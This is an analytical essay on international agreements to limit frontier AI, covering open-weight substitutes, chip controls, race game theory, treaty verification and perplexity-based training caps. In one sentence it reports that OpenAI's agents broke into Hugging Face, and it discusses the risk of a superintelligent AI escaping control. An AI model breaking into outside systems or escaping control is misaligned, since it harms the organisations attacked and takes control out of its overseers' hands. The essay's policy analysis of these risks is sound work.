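Open-weight models are the strongest practical objection to withholding AI capabilities from foreigners. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so a capability that Washington withholds today may be free to download within about a year.

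American companies use these models too. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models. Washington would find it hard to persuade India or Indonesia to avoid models that American companies use in their own products.

In the worked example, substitutes reduce what a country loses by staying outside the club. Once outsiders can replace three-quarters of what the club denies them, even a club of nine cannot persuade the tenth country to join. Outsiders probably cannot yet replace that much of what American frontier models offer, because seven months is a long time in AI and some customers need the best. For ordinary office work and programming, a Chinese model may already be good enough, which weakens the threat of losing an American one.

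Researchers disagree about how long limits on chips can remain effective. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls export restrictions on computing power a temporary measure, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a dangerous capability. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* answers a similar objection by arguing that training a frontier model is a physical process that governments can monitor. It projects that, if current trends continue, the largest training runs of 2030 will use five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100.

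Both can be right, because one concerns the most capable models and the other concerns any given level of capability. The most capable model of 2030 may need a data centre too large to hide, while a model with today's hacking skills may by then run on modest equipment. Chip controls can therefore slow a rival's progress at the frontier for years, but they can only temporarily stop any particular dangerous skill from spreading.

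The coalition's defenders can accept this and still argue that the delay is useful. If American companies find a new hacking capability seven months before it appears in a free model, allied governments have seven months to secure their banks and power grids. Running a large open-weight model for millions of users also takes many advanced chips, so controls on chip supply still limit how widely a hostile government could use one.

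The delay is more useful against some dangers than others. Software companies can fix many flaws in seven months if they learn of them early, which is a good reason to give allies prompt access to models like Mythos. Seven months is much too short to prepare hospitals and vaccine factories for an engineered virus. To guard against that, the allies would need Chinese developers to test their models and hold back the riskiest ones, and American export controls cannot make them do it.

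## Why agreement among all the major states is hard to reach

If the United States wants Chinese developers to test their models and hold back the riskiest ones, it will probably have to accept similar requirements for American companies. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has offered to limit its own developers.

### Whether holding back pays

Simple games can show when rivals will cooperate. Suppose two equally strong countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The values here are invented:

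- If both pause, each gets 10.
- A country that wins the race and keeps control of its AI gets 20, and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.
- If a racing country loses control of its AI, both countries get −100. The chance of this is the same whether one country races or both do.

Leaders who put that chance at 5 per cent face the following payoffs (the row country's comes first):

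| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 10, 10 | −5, 14 |
| **Race** | 14, −5 | 4.5, 4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, getting 14 instead of 10 if the rival pauses and 4.5 instead of −5 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 4.5, although each would get 10 if both paused. A promise to pause does not solve the problem, because each country would gain by breaking it.

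If the leaders instead put the chance at 15 per cent, the payoffs become:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 10, 10 | −15, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, −15 | −6.5, −6.5 |

This is a stag hunt, a game named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each country now prefers to pause if its rival pauses (a payoff of 10 rather than 2), but still prefers to race if its rival races (−6.5 rather than −15). An agreement could hold, provided each side thinks the other is at least 52 per cent likely to keep it.

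The countries want the same things in both tables, which differ only in the countries' estimate of the danger. The game changes when that estimate rises above one in twelve.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. A race makes strategic sense only if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. But an AI that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and a nuclear-armed rival that saw it being developed might attack first. The usual reason for racing therefore implies that racing is very dangerous.

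Leaders can still think superintelligence is worth building, and fear a rival more than they fear losing control of their own AI. In the paper's example, an American government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its AI and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not. If the government considers both outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead and build superintelligence.

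*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model of two countries, in which racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The model varies how bad the catastrophe would be, how far ahead one country is, how much the winner gains, and how sure everyone is that superintelligence is possible. If the countries think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they think it would be less bad, they may simply race or may face a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause only if it expects the other to. The pressure to race is greatest when the countries are nearly level. A pause is easier to sustain when the prize is smaller or when there is moderate doubt that superintelligence can be built.

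Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but a pause doesn't look easy in their model. Racing is most tempting when countries are level, and the United States and China are close to that, with American AI models only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

The Trump administration has mostly acted as if the first table described its situation. Kratsios dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation", and Trump said it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor. But beliefs can change faster than interests. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of faster AI development,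 was shaken when his company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

The same two countries can also face different incentives on different subjects. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In one scenario, a defence minister negotiates limits on autonomous strike drones. The minister's best outcome is to build them while the rival holds back, so a promise from the rival would make cheating more attractive. With safe practices, a country finds it easier to adopt them when its rival does too.

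### What inspectors could check

Even in a stag hunt, each country needs evidence that the other has paused. Ideally, inspectors would look for dangerous AI itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this intractable for now, because people understand too little about what makes an AI system dangerous. It proposes checking that nobody uses AI chips for very large training runs. Inspectors would first exclude computers too weak for these runs, such as home PCs, and then verify how operators use the rest.

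Inspectors could start from the physical equipment, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides into levels. A data centre contains clusters of servers, each server contains several circuit boards, and each board carries an AI chip. The program running on the chips is called a workload. The higher levels, such as data centres, are easier to find, but inspectors would have to examine the workload to learn what the chips are doing.

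| What to check | Possible methods | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Small sites, or AI chips hidden in an ordinary data centre |
| Chips | Sales records, serial numbers, location checks, spot counts | Smuggled chips, and chips from a country's own factories |
| Training runs | Monitoring devices, limits on the links between chips, re-running parts of a logged workload | Untested equipment, and training that looks like ordinary use |
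| Research | Interviews with staff, protection for whistleblowers | Small teams, and countries where speaking up is dangerous |

Some verification may come without a treaty. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). But the bill would apply to American chips sold abroad, and China would also want to check data centres inside the United States, such as those in Texas.

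*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the most intrusive plan. Countries would declare their large groups of chips and accept continuous on-site verification. Inspectors could restrict how quickly the chips exchange data. This could block large training runs, which need thousands of chips to share results constantly. Existing chatbots could keep running, because a small group of chips can answer a user's question. If inspectors still couldn't verify compliance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

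Slow links would be less effective against reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Much of that work is the model producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. Switching off data centres entirely would stop this training too, but few governments would accept that when their companies and armed forces rely on them.

Governments also worry that inspectors will spy. Researchers hope to build devices that confirm how someone is using a chip without revealing the model or its data, but nobody has yet proved that such devices would withstand a determined government. Building and testing them doesn't require a treaty, so countries could start now.

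An inspection system doesn't have to be perfect to make cheating risky, because the chance of discovering a secret project grows the longer it runs. If inspectors had a 10 per cent chance of discovering a project each month, they would catch a year-long project about 72 per cent of the time, but a three-month project only 27 per cent. Faster AI development therefore makes the same inspections less effective, because secret projects can finish sooner.

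### Where to set the limit

Most proposals define a large training run by the number of calculations it uses. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and Biden's executive order required reports on training runs above 10^26. The measure is convenient because an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran.

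The amount of computing used to train a model is also becoming a worse guide to what the model can do. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes a very large part of the acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of computing power rather than to more computing power. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years with about 10^25. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit, which would bring many more computers under inspection.

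On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain those predictions are, so lower is better. If a model always gives the correct fragment a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss.

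Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Unlike limits on computing power, these would account for better pretraining methods, because they are based on what training achieves.

OpenAI published the loss, a measure of prediction error, for 13 of its models on code from its own software. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A treaty written in 2025 and based on the earlier trend would have been badly out of date within a year.

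Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes his company's own curve. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit, above all that it leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A cap on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

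Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much such a cap would slow progress. It compares 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on the capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. This suggests that a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, though the uncertainty range is 35 to 75 per cent of the current speed. The result may not hold for the leading closed models, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into other kinds of training.

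Companies could also cheat on the cap. A model that never uses the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to some text that occurs, yet it could be extremely capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) use this example to show why outside auditors would need to read the training code and data. They also warn that companies would keep finding better methods under the cap, and could then advance very quickly if someone lifted or broke it. They still think the cap is worthwhile, because the delay is useful and later versions could cover more kinds of progress.

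Perplexity might work well among companies that already want to slow down together, but rival governments would find it harder to use. Mowshowitz points out that scores from different developers are difficult to compare because each model splits text into fragments in its own way. Foreign inspectors would also need to run each model before its final training, which would probably require access to the company's most valuable secret. Computing power is easier to check from outside but is an increasingly poor measure of what a model can do. A treaty would probably need both measures and direct tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

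### Chips in return for safety

The United States could offer China chips in exchange for safety commitments. The Biden administration rejected such a deal in 2024, and American specialists are still divided over it. Singer opposes it, although he thinks the two governments should share methods for testing extreme risks.

McGuire, a former Biden official who worked on the chip controls, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He wants a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure on exports. Anthropic also supports tighter controls. It argued in a policy memo, described in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would release products sooner and test them less. Bessent similarly said he doubted that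 the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were far ahead.

The game theory gives their case some support, since rivals are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. But Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from tighter controls.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations takes the opposite view. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and would consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact, since they did not stop China from building powerful AI. Paul Triolo objects to the pressure strategy because he thinks Chinese experts will be less willing to discuss safety if Washington publicly treats Chinese progress as illegitimate.

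The United States would lose a lot by giving up its chip controls if they work well, while China has little reason to offer concessions for their removal if they work badly. China's few orders for Nvidia's H200 suggest that it would not give up much for second-tier chips. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said in May that chip controls were "not a major topic" at the Beijing summit, Fudan University reports.

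A trade would also be lopsided, because the United States cannot take back chips it has delivered, while China could stop testing its models at any time. One solution would be to rent China computing power in data centres abroad, which the supplier could switch off if China broke its promise. But Washington's November rule moves in the other direction, restricting exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

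*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping chips out of the safety talks. It also recommends that American officials not use the talks to press China to abandon open-weight models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its companies. This is probably the easiest way to keep the talks going, but it leaves out chips and open-weight models, the two subjects on which a bargain would change the most.

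### What other countries want

An accord between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers but leave out other countries that matter. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control essential equipment, and many other states could host a data centre for a company trying to avoid the rules. These countries don't all want the same thing from an agreement.

The leading states mainly want to protect their position. A freeze on larger models would favor whichever country was ahead when it began, so the country behind would have a reason to delay. Roussel and colleagues find a version of this problem in their model, where a country with a clear lead may pause for fear of a catastrophe while the country behind races to overtake it.

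Allies that depend on American models want access that Washington can't suddenly withdraw. India asked for that in June, and the G7 discussed a scheme of its own. A safety accord could make their position worse if it gave the United States another legal reason to withhold models. France and Britain might also refuse a freeze that kept them from building their own frontier models. To gain these countries' support, an accord would probably have to guarantee access to models that pass safety tests.

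Poorer countries often have more immediate needs, such as computing power, trained engineers and models that work in local languages. They can already get offers of help without accepting limits on AI. At the New Delhi summit, Kratsios invited countries to use parts of the American AI package, which he presented as a route to "real AI sovereignty" (White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)). China offers training programmes and free open-weight models. While the United States and China compete for customers, a government in Africa or Southeast Asia has little reason to ask either of them to slow down.

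These governments still have an interest in safety, since an engineered virus would probably do the most harm in countries with weak hospitals. A fund for computing power and testing, like the one that helped poorer countries comply with the Montreal Protocol, could give them a reason to join. The United States and China would have to pay for much of it.

### Politics at home and consensus at the UN

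A partner also has to believe that American policy will last. Days after agreeing with Xi in September on a dialogue and a warning channel, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). By November he was calling for cooperation again. A Chinese official deciding whether to accept a real limit would have trouble judging which position would still hold a few months later.

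On 29 September, Trump also signed a voluntary accord with six leading AI companies, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration won't impose binding duties on US companies, so it can't credibly promise China that it will.

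US officials also disagree among themselves. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the talks with China, but Lutnick's Commerce Department controls chip exports. They clashed in the White House Situation Room in early November, ChinaTechNews reports, and Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) attributes the dispute to wider divisions over selling American chips abroad. Bessent later played down their differences, but a Treasury concession is of little use if Commerce can undo it with a new rule.

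A treaty would offer more stability, but it needs 67 votes in the US Senate. The public may be a smaller obstacle than the politicians. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. These respondents may not accept slower growth or a Chinese lead in return, but the figure suggests that a president who wanted a treaty could find public support for one.

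UN General Assembly resolutions pass by majority vote but don't bind members. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them. The main forum for negotiating arms treaties, the 65-member Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

The last treaty the conference negotiated was the 1996 ban on nuclear tests. India blocked it, so supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. The treaty has still not entered into force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states, including the United States, China and India.

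Governments can avoid the consensus rule by voting, but they may then lose the countries they most need. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A vote on an AI treaty could end the same way. A more realistic approach would be for the United States and China to negotiate first and then open their agreement to other countries, but those countries would again have to accept or reject a text they had no part in writing.

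### What the draft treaties propose

Researchers have published full proposals to address these problems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the strictest of them, centres on a coalition led by the United States and China and would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. A thousand H100 chips could complete a run of that size in about a month.

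| Obstacle | Answer in the draft | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that a rival will race | The same ban for every party, with continuous inspection | Governments that think the danger is small still prefer to race |
| Hidden training | Declared chip clusters, slower links, power-off as a last resort | Chips that a country never declares |
| Better training methods | A low limit, and a ban on research that could get around it | Research needs few chips, so it is hard to police |
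| Unequal stakes | Countries keep access to current AI services | The ranking of countries stays roughly as it was |
| Changes of government | International inspectors with a permanent role | A party could still expel them and leave |

The low limit leaves a wide margin in case methods improve, but it would also stop nearly all frontier development. Governments would therefore have to agree with the people who proposed it about the danger before signing, and those people say the political will doesn't yet exist.

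*International Agreements on AI Safety* makes another, initially less demanding proposal: a conditional treaty under which developers could continue work above a computing threshold if they passed audits of their models, security and management. A network of safety institutes could pause a project if it judged the risk unacceptable. More governments might accept this because they wouldn't have to assume that the next model will be too dangerous. But American and Chinese institutes would have to agree on what counts as unacceptable, and each would face pressure to approve its own country's models.

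Both approaches also need a way to end a pause. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement would lift its proposed ban once there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence is safe. A country losing money under the ban would be tempted to announce that consensus before it existed.

### Why narrow agreements get through

The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons avoided nearly all of these obstacles. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither the United States nor China made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each had its own reasons to keep a person in charge of nuclear weapons. They negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but didn't have to bargain over whether to follow it.

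In game theory terms, each country preferred restraint whatever the other did. The invented example would give the same result if a two-sided race made both countries so careless that the risk rose from 15 to 25 per cent. If one country raced, the other would then get −17.5 by racing too and −15 by pausing, so each would pause without needing to trust or inspect the other.

A ban on large training runs is harder because a country that complied while its rival did not could fall behind. Each country would want proof that the other was complying, a definition of "large" that stayed up to date, and some assurance about chips. Each of these demands raises one of the disputes described above. The risk of falling behind also explains why leaders can agree that humans should be involved in major military operations but not agree on limits for autonomous drones, which could give one side an advantage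 in battle.

A narrow agreement changes little at first if both countries would have behaved the same way without it. It can still make a later change of policy more embarrassing and give officials practice working together. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the two sides might eventually discuss red lines and limits on releasing models, but only after regular exchanges have restored some trust.

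Testing is a good next subject because each government wants to know what its own models can do. Singer notes that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found its results similar to his company's. Singer suggests comparing how each side organises red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The sides would not share the prompts that get a model to reveal sensitive data, or specialised biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

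Such exchanges could make later limits easier to negotiate. If American and Chinese testers found the same dangerous ability in their own models, both governments might raise their estimates of the risk, which in the invented example is enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But the tests could also show that one country was ahead or that the danger was smaller than feared, and either result could make racing more attractive.
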